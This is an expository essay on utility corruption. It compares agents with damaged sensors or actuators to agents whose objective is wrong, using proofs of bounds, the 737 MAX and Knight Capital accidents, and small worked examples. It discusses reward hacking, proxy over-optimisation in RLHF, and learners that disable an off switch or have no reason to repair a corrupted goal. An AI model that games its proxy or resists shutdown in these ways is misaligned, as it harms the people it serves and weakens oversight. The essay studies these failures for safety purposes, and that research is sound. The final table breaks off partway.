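# Utility Corruption: Why an Agent with a Corrupted Objective Can Do Worse Than No Agent

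## The parts of an agent, and the value of having no agent

Utility corruption is any accident, error or learning failure that makes an artificial agent optimise a different standard of success from the one its designers intended. It can do more harm than an ordinary breakdown. If the arm jams on a robot that fills medicine trays in a hospital pharmacy, the hospital loses only the convenience of the robot, and the pharmacists go back to filling trays by hand, slowly, as they did before. But the arm, cameras and software might all work while a technician has set the robot to maximise the number of full trays per hour, regardless of whether the vials match the prescriptions. The robot then fills trays faster than before, mostly with whichever vials are nearest. The wards hand out wrong drugs until somebody notices, which leaves patients worse off than if the hospital had no robot.

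### The parts

In decision theory and AI research, "agent" commonly means a system that chooses actions according to their expected results. It has five parts. Sensors let it learn about the world, and actuators let it change the world. A model predicts what would follow from each course of action, a utility assigns a number to every outcome, and a search runs through possible plans and picks the one with the highest expected utility. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes Google's early self-driving car in roughly these terms. The car's sensors detect kerbs, signals, cyclists and pedestrians. Its software matches them to a stored map with one-way streets, speed limits and school zones, and an algorithm looks for the quickest route. The goal of delivering passengers safely to their destination determines which plans are good. The wheels and brakes are the actuators that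 carry out the chosen plan.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, divides an agent more coarsely into two components, a specified goal and an algorithm that computes the best behaviour for that goal. This division is often more convenient. The sensors, model, search and actuators together make up the agent's competence, and the utility determines what that competence is used for.

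A policy, π, is a rule that fixes the agent's action in every situation it may meet. The true utility, U, measures how good an outcome is by the standard the designers intended. The optimised utility, Û, is the standard the agent in fact uses. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected Û according to its model. The value of that policy to people, V(π), is the expected value of U in the real world. If the designers meant Û to approximate U, then Û is a proxy, as trays per hour is a proxy for patients who receive the right medicine. The robot contains only Û, because U exists in the intentions of the people who ordered it. The robot therefore has nothing to check its own standard against, and a better search does not solve this problem.

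Some faults are hard to assign to a part, because many agents get their score from a sensor. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues) describes an agent that prefers states in which a sensory error produces the maximum reward, although the true reward there is small. This is utility corruption by the definition above, because the error changes which outcomes the agent ranks highest, though an engineer would log it as a sensor failure. The classification depends on which part the faulty channel feeds. If a smeared lens leads the pharmacy robot to mistake one vial for another, the model is wrong, but the robot still ranks correct trays above incorrect ones. The ranking itself is wrong if a faulty counter registers every empty tray as ten full ones.

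Hibbard proposes a design that separates the two further, in which the agent computes utility from its model instead of from raw observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can neither see nor hear. He infers that they are resting in the kitchen and rates their happiness based on that inference.

The five-part picture is an idealisation. The entry *Cartesian agent* on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes an agent that stands outside the world and exchanges only sensory and motor information with it. Real agents are made of the same stuff as their surroundings. Certain mushrooms change how a person thinks, and an anvil dropped on the head destroys the brain instead of sending it a signal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) likewise lists the clean boundary between agent and world among the assumptions that fail for robots. A power surge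 may affect the model, the search and the utility at once.

It is therefore a substantive assumption that one part can fail while the others survive. The same review supports this assumption by citing Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. If the thesis is true, a fully competent agent can have a wrong goal, and its intelligence will not lead it to a better one. How often real accidents produce such an agent is a separate, empirical question.

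Present-day agents built on language models divide into different parts. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a predictive core, which developers first optimise for predicting text and then join to an engineered runtime of tools and control software. The tools serve as sensors and actuators. A web search reads information, a payment interface sends money, and an engineer can disconnect either. The "utility" of such an agent is shorthand for whatever its choices, shaped by both training and instructions, tend to bring about, since no file in the system holds Û.

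### Four meanings of "no agent"

Calling an outcome worse than no agent requires a value for having no agent. The default value, V0, is the expected true utility if the agent is absent or does nothing, and the null policy is the policy of doing nothing. At least four situations fit the description "absent or does nothing".

In the first case, the agent is absent because the hospital never buys the robot. The outcome then depends on what people do instead. They might spend the money on two more pharmacists, or on a rival's robot with worse software.

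Switching the agent off is different from having no agent, because by then the agent has already changed the world. There may be half-filled trays on the belt, and the people who used to fill the trays may be working on another floor.

An idle agent is still running but issues no commands, so someone has to decide what happens in their absence. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) presents a formal model in which a default action is used if the agent fails to output one in time. The natural default for a robot arm is to stay where it is, but a car at motorway speed has no equally harmless default, since holding the wheel straight and braking hard can each kill someone. People may also still rely on an idle agent. The pharmacists, for example, see a green light on the machine and assume that the trays are on their way.

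The last candidate is that humans carry on as before. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, builds safeguards around a baseline of this kind, in which the user handles matters alone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses one in an example where an electricity provider acquires a superintelligent coding agent to maintain the software that manages its grid. If the agent does nothing, the provider keeps the value of the grid as people run it now.

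In the grid example, all four candidates give about the same value, because the agent only proposes code changes, people accept or reject them, and electricity keeps flowing in the meantime. If the agent controlled the switches directly, the values would differ, because an idle agent would leave nobody running the grid. The four values are closest just before deployment, when people still do the work themselves, and unqualified V0 refers to the value at that moment.

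### Contemporary value

Marklund and colleagues turn this starting point into a mathematical definition. They call a policy uninformed if it has zero mutual information with both the environment and the true reward function; in other words, if an observer who saw the policy would learn nothing from it about how the world works or what the designers prefer. Their prototype is a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers, that starts from random numbers and never undergoes training. The contemporary value is the best expected true utility that any uninformed policy can achieve:

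C = max over π of E[U | π]

Strictly the maximum is a supremum, and the expectation runs over every world and every set of preferences that might turn out to be the actual one. Because the maximum stands outside the expectation, one has to settle on a single policy first and find out afterwards which world one is in. An informed agent looks first and chooses afterwards. (Marklund and colleagues write V0 for this quantity. The letter C keeps it apart from the default value.)

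Doing nothing is an uninformed policy, since anyone can choose it without any information, so C is at least the value of an idle agent averaged over the same possible worlds. C can be higher because some uninformed policies, such as watering every field once a day, do good on average. Marklund and colleagues expect no such difference in many of the settings they have in mind, where all uninformed policies do equally well on average.

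They describe performance at this level as useless but benign. Their example is a humanoid robot with cameras and motorised joints. Controlled by an untrained network, it will fall over and lie there, and it needs training before it can do anything more, good or bad. They then imagine a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images. It would rearrange the world into whatever scores highest, which may look nothing like the world people live in.

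An invented example shows where the difference comes from. A dam's control panel accepts 1,000 codes. Of these, 990 have no effect and leave the town below at a utility of 0.5. One improves the water supply, for a utility of 1, and each of the other nine floods a different district, for a utility of −1. The effect of each code varies from dam to dam. Someone who enters a code blindly gets 0.487 on average, slightly less than the 0.5 from leaving the panel alone, so C is 0.5.

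If the panel is instead given to an agent that knows all the codes but whose objective carries no information about the true utility, the average true utility is about −0.68. Such an objective ranks the eleven possible outcomes in an arbitrary order, and the agent brings about whichever ranks first. The harmless outcome accounts for 99 per cent of the codes, so entering a code at random almost always produces it. But it is only one of the eleven outcomes, so an agent that selects an outcome and then finds the code for it will produce the harmless one only one time in eleven on average. A general form of this asymmetry underlies the theorem of Marklund and colleagues on how much information a safe objective must contain.

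Whether an ignorant agent is harmless depends on its environment. Marklund and colleagues argue that even random actions by the coding agent would cause no more than minor disruptions to the grid, because writing a change that reviewers will accept takes considerable competence. That is plausible for an agent whose changes are reviewed, but much less so for one that controls the circuit breakers directly. If 600 of the dam's codes caused floods, entering a code blindly would be disastrous too, and C would remain at 0.5 only because one can still leave the panel alone. In an aircraft at cruising height with no pilot on board, even doing nothing is unsafe.

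### A baseline that moves

Marklund and colleagues think of contemporary value as the designer's starting point before any AI is deployed. Deployment then changes what people can do without the agent.

Suppose the hospital measures U by the share of patients who get the right drug on time. Eight pharmacists working by hand achieve 0.90. The robot raises the figure to 0.98, and over five years the hospital lets six of the eight posts lapse. If the arm jams now, the remaining two pharmacists manage 0.60. (The figures are invented.) The jam still only removes the robot's contribution, as it would have in the first year, but the value of having no robot has dropped by a third, so patients are far worse off than before the purchase.

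The comparison with a corrupted utility changes too. Suppose that in the fifth year a wrong setting brings the working robot down to 0.70. That is worse than the hospital did before it had a robot, but better than it would do if it switched the robot off today. The first comparison is relevant to whether buying the robot was a good idea, and the second to whether to switch it off now. The second also depends on how far ahead the hospital looks. If it can hire and train six pharmacists within a year, switching off the robot would mean a bad year followed by a return to about 0.90.

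An agent's own actions can also lower the current baseline. If a robot rearranges the shelves into an order only its software can follow, the work would go worse without it than before, even though the robot fills the trays no better. Comparing the robot only with switching it off today would therefore show an improvement.

### The claim

An accident that damages an agent's sensors or actuators but not its utility usually makes the agent less useful and leaves the true utility near the default value. The true utility can fall far below that value if the accident instead corrupts the agent's utility, because an agent that is still competent then steers the world towards outcomes nobody wanted.

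A few counterexamples would not refute the first sentence, because it states a tendency. The second states a possibility, so one clear case would establish it, though showing that the danger is common would take more evidence.

The comparison between sensors, actuators and utility has no clear originator. Marklund and colleagues come close to the second sentence when they attribute catastrophe to competence instead of incompetence, but by incompetence they mean ignorance, not a broken camera or a jammed arm. Kosoy's posts on corruption are also close. One of them, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, concerns delegative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what to aim for from a human adviser and can hand decisions back to that person. Corruption there means that the system has entered a state in which the adviser's behaviour may become arbitrary. This damages the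 source from which the agent learns the true utility, though every part of the machine may still work.

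## Damaged sensors and actuators: how far outcomes can fall

An agent with a broken camera or a missing arm still ranks outcomes correctly if its utility function is intact. How badly it can then do depends mainly on whether its model of the world includes the damage. An agent that maximises the true utility never expects to do worse than the default value if its model includes the damage, but it can do much worse if the model omits it, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX and the broker Knight Capital. These conclusions do not apply to sensor faults that also give the agent a false reward, which are a form of utility corruption.

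### Faults the agent knows about

Let Π be the set of policies that the undamaged agent can carry out. Losing an actuator removes from Π every policy that needs it. Losing a sensor removes every policy whose actions depend on its readings. For example, if the pharmacy robot's camera fails, the robot can no longer follow the rule "put the vial in the tray if the label is right", though it can still put every vial in the tray, or none. In either case, the damaged agent chooses from a smaller set, Π′, contained in Π.

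The null policy is always in Π′, because it issues no commands and depends on no observations. Hence

max over π in Π′ of E[U | π] ≥ E[U | null policy] = V0

An agent that maximises U and models its own damage correctly achieves the left-hand side, so it expects at least V0. It also expects no more than it did before the accident, because every policy in Π′ was already in Π. Each further known fault can therefore lower the agent's expected value, but not below the default, V0.

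Suppose that a correct tray is worth 1, a wrong tray costs 10, and a tray that the robot leaves to the pharmacists counts as 0. With its camera the robot earns 1 per tray. Without it, half the trays come out wrong, and filling them would yield 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 on average. A robot that knows its camera has failed stops work, and the hospital is back at 0. (The figures are invented.)

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) uses a formal model of agents that treats lost actuators in a similar way. The agent can send any sequence of commands to any actuator that might exist, and the actuators that do exist ignore commands addressed to those that don't. The paper's running example is an agent that manages a car factory. "Do nothing" is one of its five explicit actions and remains available whatever equipment is lost.

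The proof assumes that doing nothing has the same effect after the accident as before it. This holds for a motor that stops, but not for a throttle that jams open. A car with a jammed throttle can still do at least as well as it would by issuing no commands, but issuing no commands now leads to a crash. The breakage can also cause harm directly, for instance if a heavy robot arm falls on somebody. The floor applies to expected utility, so a damaged agent that takes a good gamble may still lose.

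### Faults the agent does not know about

Now suppose that a sensor has drifted or a motor has weakened, but the agent's model has not changed. V(π) is still the true expected utility of a policy π, and W(π) is the expected utility that the model predicts for it. The model's error is measured by the total variation distance, δ, which is the largest gap, across all events and policies, between an event's probability under the model and its real probability. R is the range of U, the best possible value minus the worst. At most, an error of size δ moves a probability of δ from the worst outcome to the best, which changes the expected utility by Rδ, so V(π) and W(π) never differ by more than Rδ.

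The agent picks the policy π* with the highest predicted value. Three inequalities follow:

V(π*) ≥ W(π*) − Rδ, since the prediction for π* is off by at most Rδ;

W(π*) ≥ W(null), since the agent prefers π* to doing nothing;

W(null) ≥ V0 − Rδ, since the prediction for doing nothing is also off by at most Rδ.

Together they give V(π*) ≥ V0 − 2Rδ.

If U runs from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.9, an error of 1 per cent lowers the guaranteed floor to 0.88. An error of 45 per cent lowers it to 0, the worst possible outcome, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The outcome can fall to the floor only if the model understates the value of doing nothing and overstates the value of the chosen plan, both by the full error. Many faults affect only the second prediction. For example, a weak motor makes no difference to a robot that stays idle. If the model predicts the value of doing nothing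 correctly, the floor rises to V0 − Rδ.

Small errors also add up. If the model's predictions are off by at most ε at each step, they can be off by as much as Tε after T steps. A fault that hardly affects one decision can therefore be disastrous in a system that makes the same decision a thousand times.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea about eleven minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, read about 21° higher than the right one. An engineer had fitted the left sensor the day before to replace a faulty one.

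The false reading went to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight-control software that used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. If the angle of attack is too high, the wing can stall and lose lift. MCAS was meant to counter this in manual flight with the flaps up by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It acted more than twenty times in the last six and a half minutes of the flight. The captain kept pressing a switch that trimmed the nose back up. This reset MCAS, but the false reading persisted, so MCAS could push the nose down again after five seconds.

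The captain kept the aircraft under control in this way until he handed over to the first officer, who trimmed the nose up too briefly each time. The stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 to 0.3 units in less than fifty seconds, on a scale where lower numbers mean nose-down. By then the first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

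The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the night before with the same fault. That crew switched the stabiliser trim to cut-out, which disconnects its motor, so MCAS had no further effect and the aircraft landed safely. That flight is about as close as real accidents come to a measurement of the default value, since the aircraft and the false reading were the same and the automatic system was off. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer had briefed the earlier crew about the sensor, and KNKT thought this may have helped them identify the problem.

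MCAS was a fixed rule that didn't model the world or search through plans, so the bound describes it only by analogy. The aircraft was not about to stall, but lowering the nose would have made sense if the sensor had been right that it was far too high. A model that treated the reading as true would have had a δ close to 1, and R included the lives of everyone on board, so the bound would have ruled out nothing. A similar malfunction led to a second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

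The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft and required changes, which it set out in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Several of these changes correspond to terms in the bound. The new software compares both sensors to detect a fault and then keeps MCAS from acting, so a false reading from one sensor no longer triggers it. MCAS may now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, so the effects of a single error no longer accumulate. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots always keep enough control to counter it. This narrows the range of outcomes that a mistake can produce.

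### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a program that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router took in a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. An old function called Power Peg did the same job, using a running count to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the count elsewhere in the code without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. This had no effect while the function was unused. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but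 missed the last one. The new software reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server.

Knight's router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If the router had done nothing, those orders would have gone unfilled.

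It is debatable whether this was a sensor fault. The router relied on the count to track its progress. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. On the sensor-fault reading, the router still had the goal of filling each order but could no longer detect when it had done so. One could equally describe Power Peg without its count as a program whose goal was to trade without end. Both descriptions predict the same orders, and the program contained no separate utility that an engineer could inspect to decide between them. In simple automatic systems, then, a lost sensor and a corrupted objective can be the same fault.

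An earlier accident at Knight is easier to classify. In October 2011 the firm ran a weekend test with artificial data, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate price quotes. The desk was still trying to quote sensible prices, but its data did not describe the real market. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

### What usually limits the harm

Both disasters had outcomes far below the default, but most unnoticed faults do less damage, partly because nothing selects the errors for being harmful. Suppose the agent at the dam with 1,000 codes, from the previous section, has the right goal but somebody has scrambled its table of codes. The code it enters is then in effect random, which on average is barely worse than leaving the panel alone, even though the agent's model is almost entirely wrong and the bound guarantees nothing. Knight also lost less than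 somebody trying to ruin the firm could have made it lose with the same number of trades. Its unwanted purchases and sales were of similar size, so if the whole market had risen or fallen, gains on one side would have largely offset losses on the other. The loss came to about 7 per cent of the two positions combined.

This protection is weaker for an agent that searches through many plans. The search picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which favours plans that the model overrates, and a more thorough search is more likely to find one. The protection also depends on how many mistakes are harmless. Almost all the codes at the dam are harmless, but an aircraft at 5,000 feet has much less room for error.

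Faults also tend to produce visible symptoms. On the Lion Air flight, the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude within seconds of take-off, and the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. At Knight, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about an error in the router before the market opened. But a symptom only helps if somebody can interpret it in time. The 737 MAX was supposed to display a message when its angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake the message worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. About a fifth of airlines had chosen the indicator, and Lion Air's aircraft did not have it. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Knight had not designed its e-mails as warnings, and staff did not generally read them at the time. Knight's monitoring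 screen showed the growing positions without the limits that applied to them, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

An agent with the right goal also has a reason to correct the fault. By the argument about Π and Π′, repairing a sensor gives the agent more policies to choose from and can never lower the best expected result, so repair is worth some effort. Neither MCAS nor Knight's router could reason this way, so people had to correct the faults. This was harder for the Lion Air crew because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. While the captain countered the nose-down trim, the first officer was reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Boeing had also disabled an older safeguard while MCAS was active. Pulling back on a 737's control column normally interrupts nose-down trim, but MCAS would have been useless if pilots could cancel it that way.

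Knight's technicians wanted to stop the orders and plausibly suspected the new software, so they removed it from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The old function then started on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. The technicians were agents with the right goal and a wrong model, and at that moment the firm would have been better off if they had done nothing.

People who supervise such systems therefore need limits that work before anyone has understood the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no automatic control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no limit on its total exposure that could stop the orders. In the SEC (2013) press release, Daniel Hawke, head of the agency's market abuse unit, advised brokers to ask what would happen if each component of their systems malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm.

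### Learning with a damaged body

Whether a system that learns by trial and error adapts to its own damage depends on its learning algorithm, however much experience it has. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents that do not always perform the action they choose. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards, and a discount on later rewards. Langlois and Everitt add the probability that the agent performs action a in state s if its policy is π. This probability can represent the effect of a worn motor or of a human supervisor who overrides dangerous commands.

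They then worked out which policies the common algorithms settle on:

| Method | How it treats modified actions |
|---|---|
| Direct search for the policy with the highest reward, such as evolution strategies | Takes all of them into account |
| Q-learning, which values an action as if the best available action will follow it | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, which values an action by what the agent actually does next | Takes later ones into account but ignores the one affecting the present choice |
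| Virtual Sarsa, which uses the action the policy chose next instead of the one performed | Ignores them |

The Q-learning result casts the most doubt on the floor. The equations that Q-learning solves do not include the modification, so the algorithm learns the policy that would be best for an undamaged machine, even if the machine was damaged throughout training.

In a simple example, a robot can either stay where it is, for a reward of 0, or go out onto a ledge. On the ledge, a step forward earns 10 and a step sideways loses 100, and a worn joint sends one in five attempted forward steps sideways. The expected reward for going out is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. An agent that maximises its actual reward stays put, and so does Sarsa, because the slip comes one step after the decision to go out. Q-learning correctly learns that a completed step forward earns 10, but it assumes that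 every attempted step forward will succeed. It therefore sends the robot onto the ledge, which is worse than doing nothing. More training does not help, even though the goal is correct and the training data include every fall.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an earlier set of test environments, contains a similar problem. An agent has to reach a piece of gold, and a flask of whisky is in its way. If it drinks the whisky, it then takes random actions most of the time and has trouble reaching the gold. Q-learning goes straight for the gold and drinks the whisky on the way, while Sarsa learns to walk around it. Sarsa learns about the policy it is currently following and Q-learning learns about a different one, which researchers first thought explained the difference in behavior. Langlois and Everitt showed that it doesn't, since Virtual Sarsa also learns about its current policy but behaves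 like Q-learning.

Agents should not always adapt to modifications of their actions. A supervisor who presses an off switch also modifies the agent's actions, so an agent that learns to avoid modifications may learn to disable the switch. In the experiments in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, the algorithms that avoided the whisky also disabled the off switch, while those that left the switch alone drank the whisky. Designers can avoid this tradeoff by treating the two kinds of modification differently. If the learner records the action it chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the effects of drinking as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. But the designers must know in advance which modifications are damage and which are legitimate control.

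### When the agent is destroyed

At the extreme, an accident leaves no agent at all. Kosoy considers the boundary between an agent and the world part of the agent's definition, so an event that breaks the boundary counts as destroying the agent. For the agent this is a trap, a state from which it can never recover. People care instead about what happens to the world afterwards.

In the floor proof's terms, destruction leaves only the null policy, so the agent's value falls to the default and no further. This is roughly what happens if the pharmacy robot burns out overnight in an empty room, but not if the computer flying a pilotless aircraft fails in mid-air. The default also changes over time, so a hospital that has let most of its pharmacists go does not return to its pre-robot position when the robot fails.

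The effects of the agent's past actions may also outlast it. When Knight stopped the orders, it still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, which destroying the router would not have removed. In Holtman's model, an advanced agent can build new actuators and subordinate agents. If these keep running on their last instructions, destroying the original agent does not end its influence.

Kosoy's definition also covers accidents after which something continues to act. Arbital's mind-altering mushroom, unlike its falling anvil, leaves somebody with working hands and perhaps different aims. If an intruder overwrites an agent's utility but leaves its sensors, search and actuators intact, the original agent no longer exists by Kosoy's definition, but a competent machine is still running with a goal its designers did not choose. Holtman lists making an agent degrade gracefully after a successful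 attack as an open problem.

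## A corrupted utility: why competent search loses the default as a floor

An intruder who overwrites an agent's utility can leave its sensors, actuators, model and search as good as they were. Part of the floor proof from the previous section then still holds. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest expected Û. Doing nothing is one of the agent's options, so

E[Û | π̂] ≥ E[Û | null policy]

While the utility is intact, Û is the same as U and the right-hand side is V0, so the inequality makes V0 a floor. After the corruption the inequality remains true, but both sides now measure expected Û instead of expected U. It no longer implies that E[U | π̂] is at least V0, which is what people want to know, unless something ties Û to U. The pharmacy robot that maximises full trays per hour correctly predicts that filling trays will score higher than standing still, but whether the patients are better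 off depends on what is in the trays.

The previous section's argument that extra options never hurt also fails. An extra option still cannot lower the best attainable Û, but it may raise or lower the true utility. For example, if a hospital robot fills trays with the wrong drugs, patients would be better off if its arm jammed.

A corrupted agent also has no reason to repair the fault, because restoring its original utility would lead it to choose plans that score lower by its present one. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that the ability to rewrite itself does not make a perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility any more dangerous, though its utility stays wrong. Agents that optimise imperfectly can deteriorate exponentially, because each version may choose a slightly worse successor.

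### How close the proxy has to be

The floor survives in a weakened form if U and Û are close. Suppose that they differ by at most ε for every outcome the agent can bring about. Their expected values then also differ by at most ε under every policy, and

V(π̂) ≥ E[Û | π̂] − ε ≥ E[Û | null policy] − ε ≥ V0 − 2ε

The first and last steps use the closeness of U and Û, and the middle step uses the inequality that still holds after the corruption. If U runs from 0 to 1, the default is 0.9 and ε is 0.05, the agent achieves at least 0.8. The bound has the same form as the one for a faulty model, V0 − 2Rδ, because both arguments require only a limit on the agent's error in valuing a policy.

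Tětek and colleagues prove this with the best policy in place of the null policy, because their agents have no action that counts as doing nothing. They show that the agent falls at most 2ε short of the best policy. Since the best policy is at least as good as doing nothing, the agent also does at most 2ε worse than doing nothing. If the best policy beats the default by more than 2ε, their result also guarantees that an agent with the slightly wrong utility beats the default.

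Multiplying an agent's utility by a positive number or adding a constant does not change its choices, so it is enough that some version of Û rescaled in this way stays within ε of U. Not all errors threaten the floor. The proof only requires that Û does not overstate any outcome by more than ε and does not understate the result of doing nothing by more than ε. If the proxy badly underrates a very good outcome, the agent may miss a benefit, but people are no worse off than before. The dangerous errors are mostly overestimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reflects this in its definition of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a proxy. Under that definition, hacking occurs if the proxy far exceeds the true reward for even one combination of state and action.

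### Many decisions in a row

For an agent that acts indefinitely, errors in the utility add up over time. Tětek and colleagues assume that each step yields a utility between 0 and 1 and that the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, so that a utility of 1 counts as γ one step later, γ² after two steps, and so on. The largest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If the utility is off by at most ε at each step, the total is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the agent loses at most

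2ε/(1 − γ)

compared with the best policy. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100 and the loss is at most 2. A default of 90 would give a floor of 88. As a share of the maximum, the loss is at most 2ε whatever the discount factor.

An agent can lose the full amount. Suppose that one action is worth 1 and another 1 − 2ε at every step, and that the proxy scores both at 1 − ε. The agent is indifferent and may take the worse action every time. Random errors can also cause large losses. Tětek and colleagues analyze a case where chance decides whether the proxy is ε too high or ε too low for each outcome, and find that the expected loss can reach a quarter of the worst case, or 0.5 in the example. Although the errors favor neither direction, the agent chooses after they are set, so it tends to pick outcomes that the proxy scores too high.

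Equally small errors in the model can do far more damage. If the agent's probabilities are off by at most ε at each step, the corresponding limit on the loss is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With the same numbers this comes to 99.5 out of 100, so the limit guarantees almost nothing. The paper's worst case amounts to a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks and 0 from then on. One way of running it is safe and the other has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it at each step, but the agent believes that both have a 1 per cent chance. If the agent picks the risky way, its expected total is about 33 instead of 100.

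The two kinds of accident therefore differ in how large the errors become and whether anything corrects them, since small errors cannot distinguish them. An agent that sees similar machines break at twice the predicted rate has evidence against its model, but no observation of the machines can be evidence against its utility, because the utility is not a prediction.

### Outcomes that nobody has checked

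The 2ε bound requires the proxy to be within ε of the true utility for every outcome the agent can reach, but designers can only check the proxy against their own judgement on outcomes they have seen or thought of. The agent's search also covers the remaining outcomes and favours those the proxy overrates, and a single badly overrated outcome can lead it to a bad choice. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that prefers a state in which a sensory error produces the maximum reward, even though its reward may be accurate in every other state.

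*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in the common state, where its reward is 0. From there it can move to an intermediate state, where its reward is −1 per step, and then to a goal state with a large reward, M, after which it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common or intermediate state indefinitely. The best policy is always to move on, and the worst is to enter the intermediate state and stay there, which gives an average reward of −1 per step.

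Suppose the goal is worth M = 100 and a full round takes about 1,000 steps. The best policy then earns about 0.1 per step, and an agent that never leaves the common state earns 0. Now suppose the proxy is correct in two of the three states but gives the intermediate state a score of M/20 = 5 instead of −1. This is an understandable mistake, since people value the intermediate state as the way to the goal. An agent that maximises the proxy enters the intermediate state and never leaves, because staying scores 5 per step and moving on scores only about 0.1. Its true reward is −1 per step, which is the lowest possible and worse than the 0 it would earn by doing nothing.

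The mistake of 6 points is small compared with the range of rewards, from −1 to 100. But the average rewards of the best and worst policies differ by only about 1.1, so a bound that allows a loss of 12 doesn't rule out any policy. To judge whether a proxy is close enough, designers have to compare its errors with the differences in average reward between policies, which can be tiny even when some rewards are huge.

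A test might not have revealed the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures a proxy's error as the average over the states that a policy visits. Under the best policy, the agent passes through the intermediate state once in about 1,000 steps, so the average error is about 0.006, and designers who checked the proxy against the records of a well-behaved agent would have found it almost perfect. Once the agent maximises the proxy, the error is 6 on practically every step.

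How much such an error matters depends on how hard the agent searches. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to write answers that score well with a second model, itself trained on people's preferences. He writes the score of an answer as

αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the probability that the answer is acceptable, s is a feature that people happened to reward although it does not make answers acceptable, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the score tracks q. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/λ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The parameter λ determines how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The smaller it is, the harder the model optimises.

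Suppose α is 0.8 and, of every 1,000 answers the original model writes, 999 are acceptable with s = 0 and one is unacceptable with s = 5. The acceptable answers score 0.8 and the unacceptable one scores 1. With λ = 1, training hardly changes the model, and about 0.12 per cent of its answers are unacceptable. With λ = 0.02, about 96 per cent are. Both cases use the same score, which is wrong for only one in 1,000 of the original model's answers.

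Closeness everywhere is sufficient for the floor but not necessary. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that in some environments a proxy can give a positive lower bound even if it is only weakly correlated with the true reward under a base policy (a trusted way of acting).

### A reservoir

One small example covers all of these cases. A pumping station fills a reservoir that is equally likely to be low or high, and a gauge shows which. Doing nothing is worth 60 either way. Moderate pumping is worth 90 if the reservoir is low and 40 if it is high, because the surplus water spoils some fields. Full pumping breaks the dam and is worth 0.

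An intact agent pumps moderately if the reservoir is low and does nothing if it is high, for an average of (90 + 60)/2 = 75. The table compares this with damaged agents and with agents that have a wrong objective. Its last two columns show the results when the agent also controls 97 sluice gates, each of which adds one plan.

| Agent | What it does | Three plans | 97 more plans worth 0 | 97 more plans worth 60 |
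|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Pumps moderately if low, does nothing if high | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Dead pump | Cannot pump | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Dead gauge, known | Always pumps moderately | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Reversed gauge, unnoticed | Pumps moderately if high, does nothing if low | 50 | 50 | 50 |
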